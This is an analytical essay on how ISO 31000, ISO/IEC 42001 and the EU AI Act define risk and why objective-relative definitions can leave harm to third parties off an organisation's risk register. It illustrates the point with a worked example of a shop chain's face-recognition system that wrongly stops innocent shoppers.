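# What objective-relative definitions of risk leave out for third parties and society

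## Who defines AI risk, and three definitions in use

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence manage risk by listing what might go wrong, estimating how likely and how serious each item is, and deciding what to do about it. Much of this work follows standards, which are documents in which committees of experts agree on terms, methods and requirements. Definitions of "risk" differ, however. In ISO 31000, the best-known general standard on risk management, risk is the effect of uncertainty on the objectives of the organisation applying the standard. In the European Union's AI Act, risk concerns harm, whoever suffers it. Lawyers who work from human rights start with what a person is entitled to. These differences matter most to people outside the organisation, because they can suffer harm that affects none of its objectives.

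### Who writes the standards

International standards come mainly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and, for electrical and electronic technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private associations of national standards bodies, which send experts to the drafting committees. Their joint subcommittee, SC 42, writes the ISO/IEC standards on AI. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

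Europe has its own standards organisations: CEN for most industries, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes how the committee works. Experts from industry, universities and civil society apply to join through their national standards body. Commission officials attend meetings as observers and do not take part in drafting. Agreements between the European and international bodies allow CEN to adopt an ISO text whole, so JTC 21 does not have to start from scratch.

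Few people write these standards. JTC 21 had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed its members in spring 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Drafts are confidential while in progress. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

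### Standards for organisations and standards for products

A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible for what, which documents staff keep, and how managers review and improve the work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the management-system standard for AI. A product-safety standard covers the product itself, such as a lift or a toy. It sets out which dangers the maker should look for, what protection to build in and how to test the result, so that the product is acceptably safe for the people it may hurt.

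Each type has tended to protect different people. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a report by the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, found that existing international work on AI tends "to focus on protecting the objectives of organisations using AI". Standards for the AI Act, by contrast, have to put the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals first. A 2024 European Commission presentation, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, listed where ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, differ from the Act. The differences included their definition of risk, their focus on organisations over products and their shortage of firm requirements.

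The types are harder to separate in practice. The AI Act requires anyone who markets a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system, a set of organisational processes much like those in ISO/IEC 42001. But in EU product law, "quality" means the level of safety and other public goals that the legislation is meant to achieve, so the company runs processes whose purpose the legislature has chosen. The Commission judged the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 too far from this approach and asked for a new European standard.

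Certification adds an outside check to either type of standard. An independent auditor compares the organisation's practices, or the product, with the standard and issues a certificate if they match. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore evidence that a company's management system includes a process for dealing with AI risks and that the company follows it. It is at best indirect evidence that a particular AI system is safe for the people it affects.

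Under the AI Act, "conformity assessment" applies to the system itself. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Some EU product laws let manufacturers who follow the right standards assess their own products, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirmed that they keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI. In those cases, nobody outside the company has to examine the product before it goes on sale, so the assessment depends heavily on what the standard requires.

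### How a European standard gains legal effect

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. Chatbots and some other systems must meet transparency requirements. Most AI systems fall into none of these groups and face no new restrictions.

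The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems. A provider must manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible, but the Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, when the "New Approach" limited legislation to essential requirements, according to the European Ombudsman.

The Commission first sends the European standards bodies a formal request. The one for the AI Act, adopted in May 2023, covers ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The bodies write the standards, put them out for comment and vote on them. The resulting harmonised standards have no special legal standing yet. The Substack writer adamleonsmith notes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the bodies could in theory adopt gibberish. So the Commission checks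 each text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect.

That publication triggers the presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the Act, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A system built to the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. The presumption is rebuttable, but an authority that doubts the system has to show that it falls short, whereas otherwise the provider would have to show that it complies.

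Providers may use ISO/IEC 42001, or rules of their own, as evidence of compliance, but they must document how those rules satisfy the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 may become a European standard without gaining the presumption of conformity. In early 2026 CEN and CENELEC were consulting on adopting it directly, but they did not intend it as a harmonised standard under the Act.

EN 18286, on quality management systems for providers, was the first AI standard to complete the whole process. The draft drew 1,288 comments at public enquiry, and when the enquiry closed in January 2026 it had missed both thresholds for approval, one counting national members and the other weighting them by population. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital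 regulation, the Official Journal then published the standard's reference, with effect from 14 October 2026. The corresponding standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft.

### When the high-risk rules apply

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on lifts and toys, and AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The requirements for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later.

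The standards were late, and so were the official guidance and the national authorities that were to enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council gave these delays as their reason for postponing the high-risk requirements, in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The dates are now:

| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
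| AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A company may also keep selling identical units of a model without meeting the new requirements if the first unit went on sale lawfully before the relevant date. This exemption ends when the company significantly changes the design or, for systems intended for use by public authorities, on 2 August 2030 at the latest. Someone who encounters a high-risk system in 2029 may therefore be dealing with one that has never had to meet the high-risk rules.

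The postponement did not affect the Act's definition of risk, which is in the first chapter and has applied since 2 February 2025. The amendments did not change the wording of that definition or the definitions of provider and deployer.

### Provider, deployer, user and third party

A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for a professional purpose. A company that commissions a system and runs it under its own brand can be both.

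A user is the person who actually works with the system or turns to it for an answer: a clerk reading a score, a customer typing to a chatbot. A third party, or non-user, is anyone the system affects who is neither its provider, its deployer nor its user. The Act's long list of definitions has no entry for either of these. Its nearest approach is the definition of AI literacy, which mentions "affected persons" next to providers and deployers. (In the phrase "third-party conformity assessment" the words have an unrelated meaning, that of an independent assessor.)

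The following example, with invented figures, includes all four roles. A shop chain scans faces on 1,000,000 visits a year to spot known thieves. The system produces 1,000 alerts in the year, and 400 of them are wrong. Theft falls by $300,000. Each wrongly stopped shopper suffers an assumed loss of $1,500. Twenty of these shoppers complain, and the chain pays them $2,000 each. Members of a minority make 20% of the visits and suffer 240 of the 400 wrong stops.

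If the chain bought the software from a firm that sells it under its own name, that firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The guards who act on the alerts are users. The shoppers are third parties, including the great majority who are never stopped. In the EU, the software would fit the Act's definition of a remote biometric identification system, since it identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their faces with a database. Biometrics is an Annex III area, so the date for this system would be 2 December 2027.

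### The three definitions

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Risk in this sense ("objective-relative risk" for short) is always relative to somebody's aims and can be a gain as well as a loss.

Harm-centred risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, whoever suffers the harm. The AI Act uses this definition, which does not refer to anyone's objectives.

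Under a rights-based framing, the question is whether a system interferes with a person's rights and, if so, whether anything justifies the interference. The size of the damage may affect the answer, but a person can have a complaint without suffering any measurable loss.

ISO publishes both definitions, for different purposes, so the divide is not between ISO and the EU. The European Commission pointed out in its 2024 presentation that the Act's definition agrees with ISO Guide 51, the guide for people who write safety provisions into standards. The Act also combines harm with rights, because the risks that providers must manage include risks to fundamental rights. EU legislators apply the rights test to their own laws too. When they banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent, in the July 2026 amendments, they explained that the ban was a justified interference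 with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business because it had a basis in law, served the general interest, left the essence of those freedoms intact and was proportionate.

In practice, the choice of definition first affects the risk register, where an organisation lists each risk, its estimated size, the measures against it and who is in charge. If something does not count as a risk, it is left off the register and nobody has the job of estimating or reducing it. At the shop chain, a manager who defines risk by objectives will enter the wrong stops if they threaten something the chain wants, such as sales, a good name or a declared policy of treating customers fairly. A manager who defines risk by harm enters them because people get hurt, including the shoppers who go home and never complain. A rights lawyer would start earlier, with the scan, and ask what entitles the chain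 to read the face of everyone who walks in.

The other effect comes at the end of the process, when someone has to decide whether the organisation may run the residual risk, since protective measures rarely remove a risk completely. When risk is defined relative to objectives, the organisation makes that decision by its own criteria. Under the AI Act's harm-centred rules, the provider still makes the first judgement, but within legal requirements, and a public authority can dispute the result. Where rights are at stake, a court may make the final decision, and the company's willingness to accept the risk does not settle whether it may impose that risk on others.

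## Risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives

ISO published its ISO 31000 guidelines in November 2009 and revised them in 2018. Any company, public body, association or individual can use them for any type of risk, and ISO calls all of these users "organizations" for convenience. ISO did not intend the guidelines for certification, but it did intend them to harmonize other standards on risk, which is how its definition of risk reached fields such as AI.

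### The definition and its notes

The first edition of ISO's *Risk management* (2009) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and adds five notes, which contain most of the definition's meaning.

An effect is a deviation from what was expected, for better or worse. If a shop expects thefts to fall by a tenth and they fall by a fifth, that is an effect, just as a rise in thefts would be.

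Uncertainty is a complete or partial lack of information about an event, its consequences or its likelihood, so it covers more than chance. A manager who has never measured a face-recognition system's error rate is uncertain about it, even if the rate is steady.

The 2009 notes give financial, health and safety, and environmental goals as examples of objectives, which can apply at different levels, from the strategy of a whole organisation to a single product. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the 2018 version, which has only three notes and omits the explanation of uncertainty and the examples of objectives. Neither version lists any objective that every organisation must have.

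The definition also does not specify whose objectives count. The 2009 introduction refers to "an organization's objectives". Managers consider people outside the organisation in a step called "establishing the context", when they set down their objectives, surroundings, stakeholders and criteria for judging risks. Stakeholders include anyone a decision can affect, and managers should consult them. But ISO defines the external context as the environment in which the organisation pursues its objectives, so learning of a stakeholder's loss does not by itself make that loss a risk.

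### Where the definition came from

ISO/IEC's Guide 73, *Risk management* (2002), a vocabulary for people who write standards, defined risk as the "combination of the probability of an event and its consequence". ISO's 2009 wording replaced this definition, although it is commonly said to have replaced "chance or probability of loss". The 2002 definition already covered gains, because in fields such as finance a change in exchange rates can help a company as easily as hurt it. For safety, the guide sent readers to a separate document, Guide 51, in which consequences are always negative.

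Definitions of risk already referred to objectives before 2009. An Australian and New Zealand standard of 2004, AS/NZS 4360, defined risk as the chance of something happening that will have an impact on objectives. According to Marsden's lecture slides, *The ISO 31000 standard on risk management*, the ISO working group started in 2005 with that standard as its first draft. Definitions used in project management were similar. The project-risk consultant David Hillson compared ISO's wording with nine older definitions, eight of which mention objectives or goals. A project usually has a client, a budget and a deadline, so its objectives are easy to find and few people ask whose they are. ISO applied this way of thinking to every kind of organisation and risk.

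Kevin Knight, who chaired the ISO 31000 working group, described it in *Transitioning to the New Risk Management Standard* (Knight, 2009) as a "paramount standard" that would guide all other ISO and IEC standards on the process of managing risk and replace the national ones. Grant Purdy, a principal author of the standard, presented it to researchers in *ISO 31000:2009* (Purdy, 2010) as a simple way of thinking that would begin to clear up the inconsistent definitions then in use. He reported that the text had gone through seven drafts in four years, with contributions from hundreds of risk professionals.

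In a talk reported in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *New ISO risk management standard* (2009), Purdy also explained that the new definition moves the emphasis from "the event" to "the effect". A fall in the dollar, for example, is one event, but it is good for an exporter and bad for an importer. Anyone making a decision needs to know how the fall would affect their own plans. On this view, risk management belongs in ordinary decision-making and is more than a list of possible accidents. Security Solutions Media's *New ISO 31000 risk management* (2018) made the same point about the second edition, and said a key benefit is that organisations have to tailor risk management to their own needs and objectives.

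There was also a practical argument for defining risk in terms of objectives. The definition fits organizations as different as a bank, a hospital and a chemical plant, because each is trying to achieve something. In *L'ISO 31000 en 10 Questions*, Motet called ISO 31000 an umbrella standard that lets different industries communicate using a shared vocabulary. He expected it to make training easier, since teachers would no longer have to present each industry's practice separately.

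Marsden, citing Purdy, recounts that the IEC's Advisory Committee on Safety withdrew its support from the working group. The committee argued that a general process should exclude safety risks because they are a special case, and that any risk to people is unacceptable. The working group answered that most human activities involve some risk to safety and that a uniform process for managing risks is useful. This is a good answer to the committee's second argument, since a rule against all risk to people would forbid driving, but a weaker answer to the first. Two risks can go through the same process and still need different definitions, as ISO itself had accepted in 2002 when it left safety to Guide 51.

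### A formal statement

A little notation makes it easier to see what the definition includes. Let *X* stand for all the variables that an organisation has objectives about, and *Y* for everything else that might matter to somebody. The organisation scores outcomes with a function *V*(*X*). For a company this might be yearly profit, and for a hospital some mixture of recoveries and costs. Let *v* be the score that the organisation expects. The deviation is then

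*D* = *V*(*X*) − *v*

and the risk is the organisation's uncertainty about *D*, which a probability distribution can represent.

It follows that two courses of action carry the same risk if they give *X* the same distribution, whatever they do to *Y*. Because *D* depends only on *X*, its distribution is also the same under both actions, and so is any figure calculated from it, such as its spread or worst case.

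*Y* can still matter indirectly, by affecting *X*. People who are harmed may sue, complain to a newspaper or shop elsewhere. When this changes the score, the organisation has a reason to record the harm. How strong that reason is depends on how much the score changes, which may have little to do with how badly people were hurt.

In the shop example, suppose the chain's objectives concern only money. Its score is the $300,000 fall in theft less the $40,000 it pays to shoppers who complain, or $260,000. The $600,000 that wrongly stopped shoppers lose is part of *Y* and is not included in the calculation.

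Now suppose the chain does not know how many shoppers will complain and thinks that 10 and 30 are equally likely. At $2,000 per complaint, it will pay either $20,000 or $60,000, so its score will be $280,000 or $240,000. The expected score is $260,000, and the risk is an even chance of ending up $20,000 above or below it. If a software update then doubles wrong stops from 400 to 800, but the chain still expects 10 or 30 complaints, perhaps because most shoppers don't know where to complain, its risk is unchanged even though the shoppers' losses have doubled to $1.2 million.

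If complaints rise along with wrong stops, the chain's score reflects only part of the extra harm. One wrongly stopped shopper in twenty complains and receives $2,000, so each wrong stop costs the chain $100 on average, while it costs the shopper $1,500. A manager who looks only at the chain's score will therefore see one-fifteenth of the harm.

The chain can change this by adopting another objective. If it subtracts $1,500 from its score for every wrong stop, the shoppers' losses move from *Y* to *X* and count in full. This is consistent with ISO 31000, whose 2009 notes mention health and safety goals, so the definition is not limited to money. But the chain decides whether to adopt that objective. A competitor that cares only about profit can follow the same guidelines and reach a different list of risks without either company misapplying the definition.

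The word "expected" raises a further problem, even for a chain that cares about shoppers. With a million visits a year and a steady error rate, some 400 wrong stops are close to certain. If "expected" means "forecast", a chain that forecasts 400 wrong stops and gets 400 has seen no deviation. Marsden explains the definition with a diagram in which an organisation plans to reach a position and is pushed off course, which suggests measuring from a target instead. With a target of zero, all 400 stops are deviations, but it is still odd to call a foreseen shortfall an effect of uncertainty. The 2002 definition avoided this difficulty because ISO and the IEC noted that an event can be certain, and a certain harm has a probability of one.

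### Definitions that do not depend on objectives

Engineers had another definition long before ISO 31000. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed that risk is the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the full set of triplets. Marsden gives these examples for an industrial site:

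| Scenario | Probability per year | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on tank F | 0.000045 | 3 people killed, €20 million loss |
| Fire on tank F | 0.00012 | 1 person injured, €20 million loss |
| Large leak on pipe D | 0.001 | Environmental damage equivalent to €20 million |
| Small leak on pipe D | 0.003 | Environmental damage equivalent to €1 million |

When every consequence is uncontroversially a sum of money, an analyst can calculate the expected loss by multiplying each sum by its probability and adding the results. Marsden reserves this step for financial risks. Deaths and injuries stay in the table as deaths and injuries, and the site's managers must then consider whether the risks as a whole are acceptable.

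The shop example would add a row in which the scenario is that the software mistakes a shopper for a thief and a guard stops them, the likelihood is 1 in 2,500 visits (400 in 1,000,000), and the consequence is a loss of $1,500. Filling in this row doesn't require knowing the chain's objectives.

The row may still be missing, because someone has to choose which consequences to write down, and an analyst working for the chain may choose only those that cost the chain money. But a critic can then point out that the table is incomplete, because shoppers' losses are plainly consequences. Under an objective-relative definition, the analyst could reply that nothing is missing.

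Another approach still defines risk relative to what people care about, but without reference to an organisation. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn defined risk in 2009 as uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences "with respect to something that humans value". Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, used this definition to examine research on AI hiring tools. They criticised the research for neglecting uncertainty, because most fairness metrics capture how severe an unfair outcome is, but 75% of the time results came without any estimate of variability. They could treat unfairness as a risk without showing that it threatens an employer's objectives, because job applicants and others value fair treatment. The Society for Risk Analysis, the field's main learned society, also refers to what humans value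 in its glossary, where objectives are only one of several possible reference points.

In the notation above, Aven and Renn's definition covers any part of *Y* that people value. It does not specify how to weigh one person's values against another's, so two analysts may still disagree about how large a risk is, but they should at least agree that the shoppers face one.

Researchers who work on advanced AI have tended to prefer these broader definitions. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) based their approach on Kaplan and Garrick and on Guide 51. They set ISO 31000 aside as less relevant, arguing that it concerns organisational risk management more than safety, whereas the risks of advanced AI extend beyond the developer to society.

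### Criticisms and replies

The earliest objections to the 2009 definition were about its grammar. In *The Definition Debate*, Hillson (2009) argued that a risk is an uncertainty that would have an effect if it occurred, and that ISO had confused the uncertainty with the effect. Read literally, the definition makes delay, overspending and accidents risks, when they are what happens after a risk has materialised. Hillson feared that managers would concentrate on dealing with effects instead of preventing them. An academic project management journal invited responses, and Leybourne (2011) described three in *Summary of reflections on David Hillson's Risk Doctor briefing*. Steve Leybourne expected ISO's influence to push people into adopting the wording, but doubted that a single definition could suit everyone. Roger Atkinson thought that repeated challenges keep definitions relevant, and Anbang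 Qi saw changing definitions as another example of inevitable change.

None of these is really a defence of the wording. A better defence is that, according to the notes, people usually express risk in terms of events, their consequences and their likelihood, so a manager who follows the notes will still think about how to prevent accidents. Hillson's alternative would not help the shoppers. Hillson considers objectives to be one of three things that any definition of risk must include, so a wrong stop that does not affect the chain's objectives is not a risk under either Hillson's definition or ISO's.

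John Adams, a geographer who has written widely on risk, raised a different objection in *ISO 31000*, a critique of the standard. He complained that almost everyone else uses "risk" to mean something bad, and cited several dictionaries. COSO, whose framework many corporate auditors use, also disagreed with ISO, defining risk as the possibility that an event will adversely affect the achievement of objectives. Adams also counted 34 uses of "appropriate" in 26 pages and likened the word to an inkblot, in which each reader sees something different.

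The dispute over whether risk includes gains matters less for third parties than it may seem, because COSO's definition, which covers only losses, is still limited to losses against the organisation's objectives. The complaint about the word "appropriate" is more serious for them. If the chain must involve stakeholders appropriately but decides for itself what is appropriate, shoppers who were never asked have little basis in the text for objecting.

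Adams also questioned Purdy's description of the standard as "globally accepted", since the vast majority of people interested in managing risk had never been consulted and had probably never heard of it. At the time, the standard and its vocabulary cost 198 Swiss francs together, and Adams knew of no library that held them. According to Adams (2012), in *Is ISO 31000 fit for purpose?*, Purdy replied in print that standards may fall short of the best thinking, that the interests dominating a committee can bias the result, and that consensus requires compromise. Purdy accepted that ISO 31000 might suffer from all of these problems. Adams found the reply evasive because Purdy did not link any of them to a particular part of the standard. The complaint is fair, although Purdy's broader point, that a shared imperfect vocabulary may be better than dozens of private ones, does not depend on those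 details.

Aven (2011) made the most fundamental criticism. *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology* examined the 2009 edition of Guide 73, which contains the same definition, and argued that the guide fails to define many key concepts, above all risk, in a consistent and meaningful way. The problem appears, for example, when nobody has set an objective. Causal Capital (2012), a risk management blog, pointed out that people take some things for granted, such as staying alive, and may never think of them as objectives, although hazards clearly threaten them. The blog nonetheless considered the link between objectives and uncertainty tidy.

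Marsden's slides suggest the reply that there is always an objective to be found, because people only undertake an activity to reach some goal. Marsden adds that making the objective explicit leads to more open discussion with stakeholders, particularly when objectives compete. This is an advantage, because if the chain had to write down that its only objective was to reduce theft at the lowest cost, shoppers and regulators would at least know what objective they were disputing. But the reply only identifies the goals of whoever carries out the activity, which here is the chain scanning faces, not the shopper walking past the camera.

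A stronger reply is that shoppers have objectives of their own, even if they have never stated them. Individuals can use ISO 31000, so a shopper could in principle record a risk to the objective of buying groceries without being accused of theft. There would then be a risk wherever anyone had something to lose, and the definition would come close to Aven and Renn's. But this risk would be on the shopper's register, and nothing in the definition obliges the chain, which controls the cameras, to add it to its own. The reply also works badly for people who cannot yet have objectives, such as those not yet born.

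ISO allows other definitions of risk. In ISO 31073, the vocabulary that replaced Guide 73, ISO (2022) warns that a discipline's own terminology may have to replace the general terms. A committee writing an AI safety standard can therefore define risk as harm without breaking ISO's rules.

### The revision of ISO 31000

ISO is preparing a third edition to replace the 2018 one. It closed comments on a working draft on 8 February 2025. On 7 January 2026 it sent a committee draft to the national standards bodies for study and a ballot, according to its project page, *Risk management* (2026). The page shows that the comment period ended on 1 March and that the committee is reviewing the draft. It still uses the 2018 summary, about "managing risk faced by organizations", which does not indicate whether the definition will change.

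The committee responsible, TC 262, has 62 participating members and exchanges documents with SC 42, the AI committee. The Society for Risk Analysis is also in liaison with TC 262. ISO lists a TC 262 working group on "Societal risk management", separate from the group revising ISO 31000. The public listing includes only the group's name, with no description of its task and no published work.

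## Where an outsider's harm enters or leaves an AI management system

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", omitting the words "on objectives" that complete the definition in ISO 31000. By itself, this definition allows harm to a person outside the organisation to count as a risk, whether or not it affects anyone's objectives. But the later clause on identifying risks refers to objectives, and whether harm to an outsider gets any attention depends on how several clauses combine.

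The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the text of ISO/IEC 42001 without changes. The missing words may be absent simply because the standard takes its core definitions from the structure shared by ISO's management-system standards. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, which use the word "shall". Annex A lists 38 controls, or measures that maintain or change a risk, and Annex B explains how to apply them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits.

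ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, accompany ISO/IEC 42001. Neither contains requirements, so an organisation can ignore their guidance and still obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### A wrong stop, clause by clause

Suppose the shop chain in the earlier example wants a certificate that covers its face-recognition system. Each year the system leads guards to stop 400 innocent shoppers, 20 of whom complain.

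Clause 4.2 requires the chain to determine which interested parties are relevant to its AI management system, what relevant requirements they have, and which of those it will address. An interested party is anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it or feel affected by it, so every shopper qualifies. A "requirement" can be an unstated expectation if custom implies it. Shoppers' expectation that they can buy groceries without a guard accusing them of theft plausibly counts. The chain may recognise this expectation and still decide not to address it through the management system.

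The chain also sets its own AI objectives under clause 6.2. These must be consistent with its AI policy and take applicable requirements into account. The chain must monitor them and, if practicable, make them measurable. The standard does not prescribe their content. In this example, the chain's only objective is to reduce theft at the lowest cost.

The chain then needs criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which clause 6.1.1 also leaves to the organisation. A note to this clause lets the chain choose how to understand risk. It may use a definition from its own sector or from ISO/IEC Guide 51, where risk concerns harm. The standard therefore allows the chain to adopt a harm-centred definition but does not require it.

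Clause 6.1.2 requires the chain's risk assessment to identify "risks that aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", and then to assess what would happen to the chain, to individuals and to societies if "the identified risks" materialised. Shoppers therefore enter the analysis only through a risk that the chain has already identified. A chain that wants to reduce theft cheaply might list camera failures, higher software fees and compensation claims. If it lists compensation claims, the analyst has to consider the consequences for shoppers, and a careful analyst will include the 380 who never complain. If the chain thinks claims will be too few to affect its objective, wrong stops may not appear in the assessment at all.

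Harm to shoppers can also enter through the impact assessment required by clause 6.1.4, in which the chain must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. This duty does not depend on the chain's objectives. The chain must document the results and, under clause 8.4, repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. The chain should therefore record that the system will lead guards to stop innocent people, and that members of a minority will suffer more than their share of the stops. It must then "consider" these results in its risk assessment.

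Annex B.5 gives broad advice on what an impact assessment should cover. It includes people's legal position and life opportunities, their physical and psychological well-being, and universal human rights. It also advises organisations to take account of the needs of children, elderly people, people with impairments and workers. The possible effects on society range from greenhouse gas emissions to misinformation in elections. But an organisation that does not follow this advice does not have to explain why. Annex B also recommends that organisations consider their own principles, policies and objectives when they assess effects on individuals, so objectives may influence even this part of the process.

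Under clause 6.1.3, the chain selects measures to treat its risks and compares them with the controls in Annex A. It must write a "statement of applicability" that justifies including or excluding each control. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. Shoppers have no part in this decision, and no outside body has to agree to it.

One of the optional controls, A.8.3, would give shoppers and other interested parties a way to report adverse impacts. It could matter a great deal at a chain where 19 out of 20 wrongly stopped people say nothing. But an organisation may exclude a control if its risk assessment did not find it necessary. If the assessment overlooked the shoppers, the chain can use it to justify giving them no reporting channel, and the lack of reports will make the next assessment look sound. The control on communicating incidents, A.8.4,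 would not inform the shoppers either, because it concerns the system's users, who here are the guards.

The software supplier may have its own management system. Annex B allows a supplier to treat a risk by giving its customer suitable information to deal with it. For example, the supplier might warn the chain that errors increase in poor light, and record the risk as treated. The shopper is then safer only if the chain acts on the warning.

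### The argument for saying that outsiders can disappear

These clauses suggest the following argument:

1. An organisation identifies AI risks by reference to its AI objectives.
2. The organisation chooses those objectives.
3. Nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 obliges it to adopt an objective that protects outsiders.
4. Therefore, a harm to outsiders can be absent from the risk register, or be present without having any weight.

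Clause 6.1.2 requires organisations, at a minimum, to identify risks by their objectives, but it does not stop them from identifying other risks as well. Clause 6.1.1 may even require them to do so, because it requires the organisation to determine the risks that it needs to address to "prevent or reduce undesired effects". A false accusation of theft is an undesired effect in any ordinary sense, and a strict auditor could insist that the chain include it.

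The chain could reply that the clause does not specify who has to find the effect undesirable. The standard defines a management system as existing to establish an organisation's policies and objectives and the processes for achieving them, so the undesired effects would be those the organisation does not want. Both readings fit the words, though the auditor's is closer to how most people would understand them. The only clear requirement is that an organisation identify the risks that bear on its AI objectives.

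The chain is less free to choose its objectives than the argument suggests, because top management must commit to meeting applicable requirements, including legal ones. If discrimination or data protection law protects shoppers, the chain has to take that into account when it sets its objectives. This is useful because a company may otherwise forget a legal duty or leave nobody in charge of it. But the protection comes from the legislature, and where no law applies, the company again decides for itself.

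The standard also suggests objectives that would protect outsiders. Annex C lists eleven possible objectives, including fairness, privacy, safety and environmental impact. Its description of safety refers to human life, health, property and the environment, without limiting these to the organisation's customers. Two controls in Annex A call for objectives to guide the responsible development and use of AI. A company that adopted these suggestions in good faith would include harm to outsiders in its risk register, since any threat to fairness or safety would then be a risk to its own objectives.

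But Annex C is for information only, and organisations decide which of its objectives are relevant to them. Several of these objectives, such as maintainability and AI expertise, mainly help the organisation. The controls on responsible development and use do not specify what the objectives should be, and an organisation can exclude these controls if it justifies doing so. ISO does require every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, so the main clauses can single out a concern that extends far beyond the organisation. But the organisation may decide that climate change is not relevant.

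ISO had a good reason to leave objectives open, since the standard, like ISO 31000, is for organisations of every kind. A list of compulsory objectives would have to be vague enough to suit all of them, or it would be wrong for some. It would also have a private body decide how much harm a hospital or an arms manufacturer may cause, which many people would rather leave to legislatures. This explains why the standard does not require organisations to adopt an objective for outsiders, but it also means that an organisation can leave one out.

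### What the impact assessment changes

The impact assessment is the best answer to the argument, because it is compulsory and does not start from the organization's objectives. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes it as a requirement for systems with a high potential impact, but clause 6.1.4 sets no such threshold. A retail chain that has never considered how its system affects shoppers has not met the standard, even if its list of risks to its own objectives is complete.

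The argument should therefore conclude only that a foreseeable harm to outsiders can be missing from the risk register, or be given no weight there, even though it should appear in the impact assessment.

Defenders of the standard can go further and cite clause 3.24, which defines an impact assessment as a process by which an organisation has its impacts "identified, evaluated and addressed". If the chain finds that it will harm 400 people and does nothing, it has not addressed the harm, so arguably it has not carried out an impact assessment.

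This is a serious argument, but the standard has no test of whether an organisation has adequately addressed an impact. Annex B lists "acceptance decisions" among the possible elements of an impact assessment, along with measures to reduce harm. A manager who reads the finding, decides the benefits justify the impact and signs the form could claim to have addressed it. Clause 6.1.4 adds only that the organisation must consider the results in its risk assessment. An auditor can ask for evidence that the chain's risk team discussed the results, but would find it much harder to fail the chain for changing nothing afterwards.

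Writing the harm down may still lead a manager to reconsider, for example if they have to sign a document predicting 400 false accusations, particularly one that a court could later order the company to produce. Publicity would add to this pressure, but the standard does not require organisations to publicise the results. An organisation "can" make them available to relevant interested parties, and the organisation itself defines who those parties are.

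### How far the companion standards extend it

BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the British edition of the guidance on AI risk management, follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and uses its definitions, so risk is again relative to objectives. The guidance does recommend that organisations consider the whole system's effects on the environment and stakeholders, and ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to it for a way to analyse effects on individuals and societies together with effects on the organisation. This widens the analysis but does not change who decides how much the effects matter. CEN adopted the text unchanged as a European standard in February 2024, but this did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

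ISO/IEC 42005 adds more coverage of outsiders. ISO (2025) recommends using it at every stage, from design until after the system is on the market. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) has separate headings for directly affected interested parties, other relevant interested parties and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and an annex classifies harms and benefits. An analyst who worked through these headings would be unlikely to miss the shoppers.

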